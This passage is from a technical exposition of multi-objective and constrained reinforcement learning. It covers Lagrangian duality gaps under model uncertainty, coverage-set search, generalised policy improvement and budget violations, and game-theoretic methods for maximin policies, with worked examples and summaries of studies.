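All these results depend on linearity, which is lost when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that the Lagrangian method can then give the wrong value.

Its counterexample has a home state, where the agent earns 1 per step, and an away state, from which it always returns home. At home, one action keeps the agent there, and the other sends it away with a probability known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent's discounted time away must meet a minimum even in the worst case. The paper sets this minimum at 1 with $\gamma=0.5$, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so a minimum of 0.1 illustrates the point better.

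The worst case for the constraint is that the agent rarely leaves when it tries to, and the worst case for the reward is that it leaves often. If a memoryless policy guarantees a total of $u$ in the away state, its guaranteed total at home is

$$\frac{2-u}{1+u}.$$

This curve bends below the straight line between its endpoints. At $u=0.1$ its value is 1.727, the best a memoryless policy can achieve. The best bound from any Lagrange multiplier lies on the straight line, at 1.755. With known transition probabilities, the two values would be equal.

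The agent can close this gap by choosing at random between two policies at the start. With probability 0.45 it tries to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise it never leaves. This guarantees 0.1 in the away state and 1.755 at home. With known dynamics, some memoryless policy would do equally well, because it could reproduce the average occupancy measure. With uncertain dynamics, the memoryless policy that reproduces this average depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so no single memoryless policy reproduces it in every case. According to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong duality does hold for a different class of policies.

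## Finding a covering set and combining its policies

To compute a coverage set, a planner must choose which reward weightings to solve for. If it uses a uniform grid, most of the solves are wasted. The planner can also get more out of a small set of policies by combining them, which matters when each policy takes a lot of computation to train. Cost budgets barely affect the search, but they make some ways of combining policies unsafe.

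### Solving at the corners

Optimistic linear support builds a coverage set by solving a series of ordinary single-reward problems. Any solver will do, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a deep neural network. The planner works as follows:

1. Solve the problem at each extreme weighting, which puts all the weight on one measure, and store the policies.
2. Find the corner weightings, where stored policies tie for best.
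3. At each corner, calculate an optimistic bound on the best possible return, and pick the corner where this bound exceeds the best stored return by the most.
4. Solve the problem there. If the new policy beats the stored ones, store it, delete the corners it has made obsolete and calculate the new ones. If not, mark the corner as checked.
5. Stop when every corner has been checked.

The bound at a weighting $w$ is

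$$\max_x\ w\cdot x\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^j\cdot x\le V(w^j)\ \text{ for every weighting } w^j \text{ solved so far},$$

where $x$ is an imaginary return vector, as good at $w$ as the earlier solutions allow. With two measures, the bound lies on the straight line between the values of $V$ at the nearest solved weightings on either side, as in PALM.

The three-action example with its budget takes five solves, each an ordinary constrained linear program:

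| $w_1$ | Best stored return | Optimistic bound | Best feasible return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3 | store (0, 3) |
| 1 | – | – | 1.8 | store (1.8, 0.6) |
| 4/7 | 1.286 | 2.314 | 1.457 | store (1.2, 1.8) |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | no improvement |
| 2/3 | 1.4 | 1.533 | 1.4 | no improvement |

The first two policies tie at a weight of 4/7. The third policy beats both there, so two new corners, at 1/2 and 2/3, replace that one. The planner tries 1/2 first because its gap of 0.15 is larger than the gap of 0.133 at 2/3.

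Checking corners is enough because the shortfall is always largest at a corner, as in Regan and Boutilier's 2011 algorithm. The optimistic bound adds a way to choose a corner without first solving the problem at all of them. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a search of this kind ends, because finitely many deterministic policies can produce only finitely many corners and the search never rechecks a corner. With budgets, the feasible return polytope also has finitely many corners, so the search still ends as long as the solver returns only policies that meet the budgets.

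Two of the five solves in the example only confirmed that no policy was missing. With more measures, corner weightings can far outnumber policies, and these confirmations can take up most of the computation.

### Moving to neighbouring policies

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, avoid repeated planning. They solve the MDP once, at any weighting with all weights positive, and after that they only evaluate policies. From each policy on the Pareto front, the search

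- evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state;
- discards those that another of them dominates;
- builds the convex hull of the remaining return vectors and the current one;
- keeps the faces that touch the current policy and lie on the Pareto front, and adds their other corners to the queue.

With 20 states and 4 actions, each policy has 60 such neighbours. Evaluating a neighbour means solving a system of linear equations, which takes much less computation than planning.

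The search works because two policies joined by an edge of the return polytope almost always differ in a single state. All policies on an edge are optimal for the same weights, so averaging the action probabilities of the two end policies must give returns on that edge, which is straight. The returns follow a straight line if the end policies differ in one state, but for almost all transition probabilities and rewards they follow a curve if the policies differ in several.

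"Almost all" allows exceptions. Suppose an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, stays there, and in either state chooses between the reward pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) joins policies that differ in both states, and the policies that differ from each endpoint in only one state lie at its midpoint. Hand-written rewards often repeat the same few numbers, so software should handle such ties.

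Luo and Pappas prove a version for long-run averages that has no exceptions because it concerns the occupancy polytope, where policies at neighbouring corners always differ in exactly one state. The exceptions arise when a larger face of the occupancy polytope maps onto a single edge of the return polytope. Luo and Pappas apply their result to a sensor that trades estimation error against how often it transmits. For every penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold. The search therefore only has to compare neighbouring thresholds, and it finds the whole front without solving any MDP. When 30% of transmissions succeed, one threshold is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so a sweep through penalties in that range would keep finding the same policy.

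Li, Ju and Shroff compared their neighbour search with optimistic linear support on problems with 5 and 8 states and four measures. The running time of optimistic linear support rose sharply when the problems grew slightly, while that of the neighbour search rose much more slowly. These problems are tiny, and the comparison assumes a known model. Optimistic linear support can use a solver that learns by trial and error, whereas errors in evaluating policies could lead the neighbour search off the true front. However, the neighbour search also finds the faces between the corners. With three or more measures, a list of corners does not directly show which of their mixtures are on the front. A user with nonlinear preferences may need the faces, which are unnecessary when the weights are linear.

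With budgets, the one-state rule fails if the planner applies it directly to the feasible region, because some of that region's corners are mixtures of policies. The planner should instead search for a joint coverage set, treating each cost as an extra measure.

### Combining policies state by state

A stored policy is more useful if the planner knows what it earns from every state, not only from the start. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are

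$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

one discounted total per measure. When the weights become known, $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$ gives the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, with no further learning.

The simplest way to use a list is to pick the policy with the highest return from the start and follow it throughout. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, call this a set-max policy. Generalised policy improvement, or GPI, instead makes a fresh choice in every state:

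$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ w\cdot\psi^{i}(s,a).$$

The GPI policy is at least as good as every policy on the list, from every state. To see why, write $Q^i(s,a)=w\cdot\psi^i(s,a)$ and let $Q^{\max}$ be the largest of these values. A stored policy's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing, and continuing with that policy cannot be worth more than the best entry in $Q^{\max}$. Therefore

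$$Q^{\max}(s,a)\ \le\ w\cdot r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^{\max}(s',b).$$

GPI takes the action $b$ that attains this maximum, so the right side is the value of taking $a$, letting GPI choose one action, and then following a stored policy. Applying the inequality again to its own right side lets GPI choose one more action without lowering the value. Each application also shrinks the part that still depends on stored policies by a factor of $\gamma$, so in the limit the right side is the value of taking $a$ and then following GPI forever.

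The three-action example has only one state, so a two-step problem shows the gain better. Both steps count equally:

| Step | Action $x$ | Action $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | reward (3, 0), cost 1 | reward (0, 1), cost 0 |
| Second | reward (1, 0), cost 0 | reward (0, 3), cost 1 |

This example leaves out the costs. Suppose the list holds "always $x$", with return vector (4, 0), and "always $y$", with (0, 4). At equal weights, each has a return of 2. In the first step, GPI assigns $x$ a value of 3, which is 1.5 for that step plus the 1.5 that "always $y$" would earn afterwards. It assigns $y$ a value of 2. The agent therefore takes $x$ and then $y$, for a return of 3. This policy has return vector (3, 3) and is in the coverage set but not on the list.

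*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) combines the two methods, so that an agent can apply GPI to whatever policies the search has found so far. On Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem where a submarine must balance treasure value against travel time, the stored policies alone completed the coverage set at the 13th iteration, and the same policies with GPI completed it earlier.

The general guarantee is weaker than such results suggest. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, restate a 2017 bound for policies that are optimal at weightings $w^i$, when the estimated values are wrong by at most $\epsilon$. GPI then falls short of the optimum by at most

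$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_i\|w-w^i\|+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a reward vector. The bound depends on the distance to the nearest stored weighting, like the bound for a grid, so it gives no credit for combining policies. It also magnifies errors. With $\gamma=0.95$, value errors of 0.01 allow a loss of 0.4 in the discounted total.

### Switching can break a budget

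Now suppose each policy also has a total cost budget of 1. "Always $x$" incurs a cost of 1 in the first step and "always $y$" incurs a cost of 1 in the second, so both meet the budget exactly. GPI at equal weights takes the costly action in both steps and exceeds the budget with a total cost of 2. The proof above does not rule this out because it covers only reward.

A set-max policy cannot fail in this way, because the agent follows a single feasible policy from start to finish. Drawing one feasible policy at random at the start also keeps the expected cost within budget.

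*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends GPI to budgets with a Lagrange multiplier, so that the agent compares actions by reward minus a penalty on cost. In simulations, the agent visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives did, but this does not guarantee that it meets a budget. In the two-step problem, no multiplier gives a good result. With a multiplier below 1, the agent still takes $x$ and then $y$ and exceeds the budget. Above 1, it takes $y$ and then $x$, which incurs no cost but earns 1, half of what either stored policy earns. At exactly 1, all actions tie. Szepesvári describes this difficulty for penalised rewards in general.

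The agent can instead track its remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds this budget to the state and allows an action only if the budget covers the lowest cost achievable afterwards. In the example, an agent that takes $x$ first has no budget left, so it must take $x$ again, and it earns 2 within the budget. For several costs, the paper applies this check to each cost separately, which can be too weak. At a junction where turning left avoids noise and turning right avoids wear, the agent passes both checks on arrival although neither turn avoids both costs.

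### Sets built for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues look for the weighting where the current set of policies earns least, whereas optimistic linear support looks for the one where the set falls furthest short of the optimum. Their features lie between 0 and 1, and their weights can be any vector of length at most 1, including those with negative entries. The algorithm trains a first policy for a random weighting. It then repeatedly solves a convex problem to find the weights at which the set-max policy earns least, trains a policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the new policy earns no more at those weights than the set already did.

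Each policy added to the set strictly raises the worst-case return. Because the ball is round, only one weighting gives the worst case, and the new policy has a higher return than the set at that weighting. A weight set with flat sides can have several worst weightings, so improving the return at one of them may leave the worst case unchanged.

No set of policies can guarantee a return above $-1/\sqrt d$ when each policy's normalised feature totals are non-negative and sum to 1, as they do when every state belongs to exactly one of $d$ categories. This is because every policy earns exactly $-1/\sqrt d$ if every weight is $-1/\sqrt d$.

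By the minimax theorem, if the weight set is convex, an agent that learns the weights and then picks the best policy in the set is guaranteed no more than an agent that commits in advance to the best mixture of those policies. With five categories, a policy that divides its time evenly among them guarantees $-0.447$, which is the highest possible guarantee. Choosing from the set can still earn more when the weights are not the worst case. For example, if only the first category has any reward, with weight 1, a specialist in that category earns 1 and the even policy earns 0.2.

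GPI can exceed this limit because it produces policies that are not mixtures of the stored ones. In the two-step problem without a budget, when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the set-max policy and the best mixture each guarantee a return of 2, while GPI guarantees 3.

Zahavy and colleagues tested their algorithm in a 10-by-10 grid world with four kinds of item and a fifth category for empty squares. It reached the ceiling on worst-case return in three iterations. They also measured the average return of set-max policies over 500 random rewards, which the algorithm does not try to maximise. It needed 4 policies to reach an average of 0.1. Two baselines, one training a policy for each feature in turn and the other using random rewards, needed 7 in one case and 9 in the other. So choosing policies for the worst case can produce a varied set that also does well on average. But the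 algorithm stops once the worst case cannot improve, even if some other weighting still lacks a good policy. A planner who wants a coverage set should use the shortfall instead.

### Letting the weights vary by state

GPI evaluates each action as if the agent will follow a single stored policy from then on. Suppose the agent in the two-step problem, again without a budget, must first choose whether to enter or to leave immediately with the reward pair (2.5, 2.5). At equal weights, entering and then following either stored policy earns 2, so an agent using GPI leaves and earns 2.5. The best policy enters, takes $x$ and then $y$, and earns 3.

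The option keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects this by giving GPI different weights in different states. A learned rule $\omega(s,w)$ takes the state and the true weights and outputs the weights GPI should use in that state. In the example, the rule outputs (1, 0) until the agent has taken $x$, and then (0, 1). The agent enters because "always $x$" has a value of 4 under (1, 0), and the agent then earns 3 under the true weights. The agent needs to store only "always $x$", since GPI can turn it into any of the three policies in the coverage set, given suitable weights in each state.

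Alegre and colleagues give an algorithm for selecting which policies to store. It starts with one policy and trains the rule at corner weightings. It then checks each corner for an action that would earn more than the one the rule leads to. If there is one, the stored policies cannot express the best behaviour at that corner, and the algorithm trains a new policy for one of the corners that failed the check. It removes redundant policies and repeats until every corner passes the check. Alegre and colleagues prove that the final set is no larger than the coverage set, and that with the learned rule it expresses an optimal policy for every weighting.

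The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal policy and, when one exists, the right rule. "No larger" also means the set can be the same size. If each weighting calls for a different corridor and the corridors never meet, the agent has to store a policy for each. Even when the set is smaller, some of the work goes into training the rule across many weightings.

Their experiments took this cost into account by giving the rule half of each iteration's interactions with the environment. They repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds:

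- In Minecart, where a cart collects two ores while saving fuel, the method came close to the best return with 2 or 3 stored policies.
- In a motorway-driving task, also with three reward features, it beat both the 2022 combination of optimistic linear support with GPI and a version of itself that chose weightings at random.
- With a simulated robot arm that moves a block towards 2, 4, 6 or 8 targets, its lead over the 2022 method grew with the number of targets, while its lead over random weightings shrank.

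The last result suggests that with many features, the flexible rule matters more than a careful choice of policies to store.

The keyboard can also handle some rewards that are not weighted sums. In a grid world where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other, the keyboard learned the task from its stored policies, while a standard learner starting from scratch failed. But no weights can make it select an action whose feature totals lie strictly inside the region spanned by the other actions' totals, and Alegre and colleagues construct a task that no keyboard can solve.

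The keyboard has the same problem as GPI under a budget, since it switches behaviour from state to state. It also picks the highest-scoring action, so it can randomise only by breaking ties, and many constrained problems require randomisation. A planner can instead include the costs among the features, use the keyboard to express the members of the joint coverage set, and mix those as whole policies. The stored set can stay small, and the mixture meets the budget in expectation if the cost estimates are right.

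### One network for every weighting

A neural network that takes the weights as an extra input can replace the list of policies. But Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) point out in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that with linear weights, the best return vector jumps from corner to corner. As a result, a small change in the weights can require a large change in behaviour, and the policies between the corners are hard to reach.

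They replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation,

$$u(J,\omega)=-\tau\log\sum_k\exp\!\Big(\frac{\omega_k\,(I_k-J_k)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $I_k$ is at least the best achievable return on measure $k$. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the agent minimises the largest weighted gap. For finite MDPs with known dynamics, they prove that each preference $\omega$ with positive entries has exactly one best return vector, that this vector is Pareto optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some preference. If every entry of $\omega$ stays above a fixed positive number, the best return vector also changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in $\omega$. Their tabular algorithm comes within a constant times $1/k$ of the best utility after $k$ steps. None of these guarantees covers the neural network, which only imitates the tabular update.

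The preference $\omega$ also differs from a reward weighting. In the three-action example with its budget, with $\tau$ near zero and $I$ equal to the best feasible returns (1.8, 3), the preference (0.8, 0.2) leads to the return vector (1.4, 1.4). A user whose true reward weights are (0.8, 0.2) would get a weighted return of 1.4 from this vector, although (1.8, 0.6) is available and would give 1.56. This user has to search over $\omega$ for the policy with the highest weighted return.

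The experiments show a similar difference between covering the front and serving linear weights. Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds per task. Their method had the best average rank for hypervolume, which measures how much of the return space the policies dominate, at 1.75 against 3.75 for the best method from other groups. For expected utility, which averages over users' preferences, its rank was 3.12 against 3.38, and both ranks had error margins of more than 0.5. The evidence that users gain much from the network's better coverage of the front is therefore weak.

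Budgets are a greater problem for a network than for a list. According to *BECON* (2026), most methods that take preferences as input do not model which behaviour is feasible, and methods that adapt to different cost limits usually need the limit as a known input. A network that meets the budget at the weightings used in training may still exceed it at weightings in between. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes two risky turns in a row. One policy takes only the first turn and another takes only the second, so neither incurs the cost. A network halfway between them, which takes each turn independently with probability 1/2, incurs it in a quarter of runs.

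The network in this example averages action probabilities, which differs from averaging occupancy measures. In their work on safe learning, Li, Shu and colleagues get a single safe policy by averaging the occupancy measures of the policies used during training. A planner who already has a network can measure the cost of its policy at the user's weights before running it. If that policy costs 0.5 against a budget of 0.4, and a zero-cost policy is available, the agent can follow the network's policy in 80% of runs and the zero-cost policy in the rest.

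## Learning one robust policy by playing against the weights

The linear program for a maximin policy needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. A designer who has only a simulator, or too many states to list, can instead approximate the policy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. The method treats the search as a repeated game in which an agent picks a policy, an opponent picks reward weights under which that policy earns little, and a regulator raises the penalty for any constraint the policy violates. The average of the policies from all rounds approaches the maximin policy, though the policy from any one round may be poor.

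### The rules of the game

The agent wants the following payoff to be high, and the other two players want it to be low:

$$L(\pi,w,\lambda)=w\cdot J(\pi)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(b_k-c_k(\pi)\big).$$

The weights $w$ come from the weight set $W$, and each price $\lambda_k$ lies between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$. In round $t$:

- The agent trains a policy $\pi_t$ that maximises $w_t\cdot J(\pi)-\lambda_t\cdot c(\pi)$, which is a problem with a single reward.
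- The opponent keeps a probability $q_j$ for each corner $w^j$ of the weight set. It multiplies $q_j$ by $\exp(-\eta\,w^j\cdot J(\pi_t))$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and plays the average $w_{t+1}=\sum_j q_j w^j$. Corners where the policy earned little therefore gain probability.
- The regulator adds $\eta'\,(c_k(\pi_t)-b_k)$ to each price and cuts the result off at 0 and $\Lambda$.

The opponent uses the multiplicative weights rule, and the regulator takes a gradient step. After $T$ rounds, the designer mixes the $T$ policies, giving each a share of $1/T$.

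### Why the average works

In a repeated game, a player's regret is how much better it would have done with the best single choice, made in hindsight and kept for every round. (This is not the regret of a policy under given weights.) Let $R$ be the combined regret of the opponent and the regulator, $v$ the maximin value, and $\bar J$ and $\bar c$ the average returns and costs. Then

$$\min_{w}\ w\cdot\bar J+\min_{\lambda}\ \lambda\cdot(b-\bar c)\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_t L(\pi_t,w_t,\lambda_t)-\frac RT\ \ge\ v-\frac RT.$$

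The first inequality is the definition of regret. The second holds because the agent could have played the maximin policy in every round. That policy stays within the budgets and earns at least $v$ at any weights, and the policy the agent trained does at least as well.

The regulator may set every multiplier to zero, so the second minimum on the left is at most zero. The mixture's worst-case return is therefore at least $v-R/T$. Let $y$ be the largest optimal multiplier in the maximin linear program. Each unit of overspending raises the best worst-case return by at most $y$, while the regulator can penalize it by $\Lambda$, so the mixture's total overspending is at most $(R/T)/(\Lambda-y)$.

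Both regrets grow only with the square root of $T$. If the returns at the $m$ corners lie in an interval of length $B$, a well-chosen step size keeps the opponent's regret below $B\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$. For the regulator, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Zinkevich's 2003 bound of $DG\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the width of the price range and $G$ the largest gradient. In the three-action example with a price cap of 3, the two bounds give an error of at most $3.57/\sqrt T$. Getting within 0.1 of the maximin value takes at most about 1,270 rounds, and halving the error takes four times as many.

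The cap on the penalty has to exceed the penalty's true value, which is 1 in the example. If the regulator can set a penalty no higher than 0.8, the agent does better by accepting it, and the average settles on an even mix of $a_1$ and $a_2$ with a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.4. A very high cap is safe but slows the method down, because the regulator's regret bound is proportional to the cap.

The designer can use the same game to find a minimax-regret policy by first computing each $V(w^j)$, then having the opponent use $w^j\cdot J(\pi_t)-V(w^j)$ instead of the return at each corner.

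### Why the latest policy can keep cycling

With two measures, a gradient step for the weights is easier to follow by hand than multiplicative weights. Suppose the opponent lowers $w_1$ by $0.1\,(J_1-J_2)$ after each round and the regulator raises the price by $0.5\,(c-0.4)$. Starting from $w_1=0.7$ and a price of 0.95, the three-action example runs as follows:

| Round | $w_1$ | Price | Value of $a_1$ | Value of $a_2$ | Value of $a_3$ | Agent plays |
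|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1 | $a_1$ |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.05 | 1.8 | 1 | $a_2$ |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1 | $a_1$ |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.35 | −0.15 | 1.8 | 1 | $a_2$ |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | $a_3$ |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1 | $a_1$ |

Round 6 repeats round 1, so the five-round cycle repeats forever. No single action is a good policy, because $a_1$ exceeds the budget, $a_2$ guarantees only 0 and $a_3$ guarantees only 1. But over each cycle the agent plays them with frequencies 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which match the maximin policy that guarantees 1.4.

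Averaging the weights instead of the policies doesn't help. Over the cycle, $w_1$ averages 0.58 and the Lagrange multiplier averages 1.15, and the best response to those averages is to always play $a_2$.

### Cost functions chosen by an adversary

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) sets up this kind of game for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An adversary chooses where to hide sensors, which determines the cost of each location, and the robot chooses a probability distribution over paths. The paper also describes a contest for welding robots with three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot, so the designer wants to maximise the lowest of the three scores, which is the maximin problem with every weighting possible.

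The planner can solve the game without averaging. It keeps a list of policies and uses a small linear program to find the adversary's best mixture of costs against that list. It then plans for this mixture, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats. The list bounds the value of the game from one side and the new plan bounds it from the other, so the planner can stop as soon as the two bounds are close.

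The method carries over to the budgeted example if the small program also includes the budget, which gives it a price:

| Policies on the list | Guaranteed return | Worst weights | Price | Upper bound | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | $a_1$ |
| $a_1$, $a_2$ | 1.2 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.2 | $a_3$ |
| $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | 1.4 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1.4 | none |

Three calls to the planner give the exact answer, whereas the general bound for averaged play guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only after more than a thousand rounds. In larger problems, though, the only general limit on the number of calls is the number of deterministic policies.

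The adversary may also have too many options to list. Placing two sensors among 100 possible locations can produce 4,950 different cost functions. McMahan and colleagues developed a "double oracle" version, in which the adversary's list also starts small and grows by one best response per round. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor placements, it took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while a commercial solver took 8,713 seconds to solve the full linear program. The solver was running short of memory on that map, which exaggerates the gap. On the smallest map, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the solver took 56.8. Double oracle was faster because its planner used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm rather than general linear programming.

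### Weights consistent with an expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, build the weight set from an expert whose policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under the true weights, and they never list the set's corners. To test a particular $w$, the planner solves the MDP with those weights. If the best policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$, comparing the two gives a linear inequality that excludes $w$. The method can use several experts, even from different environments, as long as the features and the true weights are the same. The weight set is then the intersection of the sets consistent with each expert.

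Their approach does not imitate the expert. In Huang and colleagues' example, an expert chooses between two routes:

| Route | Return under the first reward | Return under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's choice) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

With $\varepsilon=25$, both rewards are consistent with the expert, who loses only 20 under the second. Apprenticeship learning, which requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every basic reward, returns the top route. The maximin policy takes the bottom route because it guarantees 90 instead of 70. If the expert were assumed to be perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), only weightings that favour the top route or leave the two tied would remain, and the agent would have no reason to leave the top route. The chosen policy also depends on the criterion, since a minimax-regret planner with $\varepsilon=25$ would take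 the top route a third of the time, for a maximum regret of 6.7.

Huang and colleagues prove that the maximin policy can be found exactly in polynomial time using only calls to an ordinary MDP solver. Their proof uses the ellipsoid method, which surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid, tests its centre, and cuts away a part that cannot contain the solution. The method needs a test for whether some policy can achieve a given vector of feature totals. A classical theorem shows that an efficient way to maximise linear functions over a polytope also gives an efficient way to test whether a point lies in it. An MDP solver maximises linear functions over the achievable feature totals, so it can be used to build this test. The solver's answers also provide the policies that make up the final mixture. The procedure is slow because each test runs its own ellipsoid method inside the main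 one.

### When listing the corners is impractical

For a faster method, Huang and colleagues return to averaged play, but they reject multiplicative weights because it stores and updates a number for every corner of the weight set. With only $m$ corners, one per objective, an update takes almost no compute compared with training a policy, and the regret bound grows only with $\sqrt{\ln m}$. But with a separate interval for each of 50 rewards, a single update would involve $2^{50}$ numbers. An expert's weight set is harder still, because the planner doesn't have a complete list of the inequalities that define it.

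Follow-the-perturbed-leader avoids the list. In each round, the agent plans for the sum of all past weights plus random noise, and the opponent picks the weights that are worst for the sum of all past feature totals plus random noise. The opponent's step minimises a linear function over the weight set, which requires only the membership test. The noise prevents the players from flipping predictably between nearly tied choices, and the regret bound depends on it. With $k$ features, the average policy after $T$ rounds falls short of the maximin value by at most

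$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt T}$$

with probability at least $1-2\xi$. The bound is loose. For 5 features, 5,000 rounds and 90% confidence it is about 4.6, although a return with normalised feature totals and weights between −1 and 1 can only lie between −5 and 5. It establishes how fast the error falls, but is no use for deciding when to stop.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on maps where each square has one of several terrain types. The expert worked on a 10-by-10 map with four types, and the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 map that also contained a fifth. They ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500. Over 100 runs, the agent never entered the unfamiliar terrain and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A baseline that knew the four familiar weights and drew the fifth at random often crossed the unfamiliar terrain. When 10% of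 moves went in a random direction, the agent kept further from that terrain but could not avoid it completely. With 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

The baseline is weak, because a designer who suspects that a terrain is dangerous would not choose its weight at random. Giving the fifth terrain type the lowest possible weight would also have kept the agent away. The method is more useful when features conflict and nobody can tell in advance which weighting is worst.

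Huang and colleagues used CartPole as their continuous task, in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. They added two zones with unknown rewards, one on each side of the centre. Expert A had trained with only the left zone, which carried a penalty, and expert B with only the right zone, which carried a bonus. An agent that had seen only expert A stayed in a narrow band between the zones. An agent that had seen both experts also moved into the right zone. The MDP solver was Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error and finds only approximate solutions. They plotted where the cart spent its time but did not compare returns.

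### A version that keeps only the latest policy

Park and colleagues avoid both the average and the transition model. Their entropy term makes the best policy change smoothly with the weights, so the latest policy can converge instead of jumping between actions. The algorithm alternates between improving a neural network's action values at the current weights and moving the weights towards those that minimise the agent's best value.

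To choose a direction, the algorithm adds small random changes to the weights, about 20 times per step. For each altered weighting, it copies the network, trains the copy for one step and records the estimated value. It fits a straight line to these values to get the slope, then moves the weights downhill and back into the set of valid weightings. In theory, the slope at given weights equals the return vector of the best policy for those weights, so the algorithm indirectly obtains the signal that the opponent uses in the repeated game.

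Their first test, Four-Room, is a maze with one item of type 1 and three of type 2. The results average five random seeds:

| Method | Type 1 collected (of 1) | Type 2 collected (of 3) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| Maximise the average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Maximise the expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent in this maze can collect everything, so the objectives do not really conflict, and the test mostly measures how well each method learns. The last method does badly because its reward stays at zero until the agent has found both types, which rarely happens early in training.

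The second test, a simulated road junction, requires a compromise between four directions. Each has its own reward, which falls as its cars wait longer, and more cars arrive from the north and south. The worst-served direction had a return of −1,455 with the new method, −1,837 when the policy maximised the expected minimum and −2,397 when it maximised the average. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.25 each but kept the rest of the algorithm, the gap between the busy and quiet directions widened again, so the improvement came from learning the weights. Neither task had a cost budget.

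### A learner and a regulator in a warehouse

Sengupta and colleagues use the regulator's side of the game. They model warehouses where people and robots move items between containers called totes to free up space. The main reward is the number of totes emptied per hour. Four constraints limit the number of large totes on the floor, the workloads of the human and robot stations, and the use of destination totes relative to source totes. The designers know these limits but not which weights would enforce them.

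In each round, the learner trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on the reward minus the current penalties. Training takes 30 episodes of 10 simulated days, with 1,440 decisions per day. The regulator then measures how far each constraint is from its limit and adjusts the penalty weights, whose sum may not exceed 20,000. The weights for large totes and robot capacity stayed at zero because those limits rarely mattered. The other two weights kept oscillating as policies alternately broke and met the constraints, while the averaged policies moved towards meeting them.

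The theory covers only the average, but in 20 runs with different random seeds, individual policies that met all four constraints appeared regularly. Here is one of them beside the study's two comparison policies:

| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Human capacity left | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner against regulator | 20.52 | 83 | yes |
| Random actions | 9.19 | −33 | no |
| No constraints | 61.81 | −563 | no |

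The constraints reduced throughput by two thirds, perhaps more than necessary, since the policy left slack in every constraint. The study does not compare this policy with one trained on carefully tuned fixed penalties, so it shows that the game can find a feasible policy in a large simulation, but not that it finds a better one than simpler methods.

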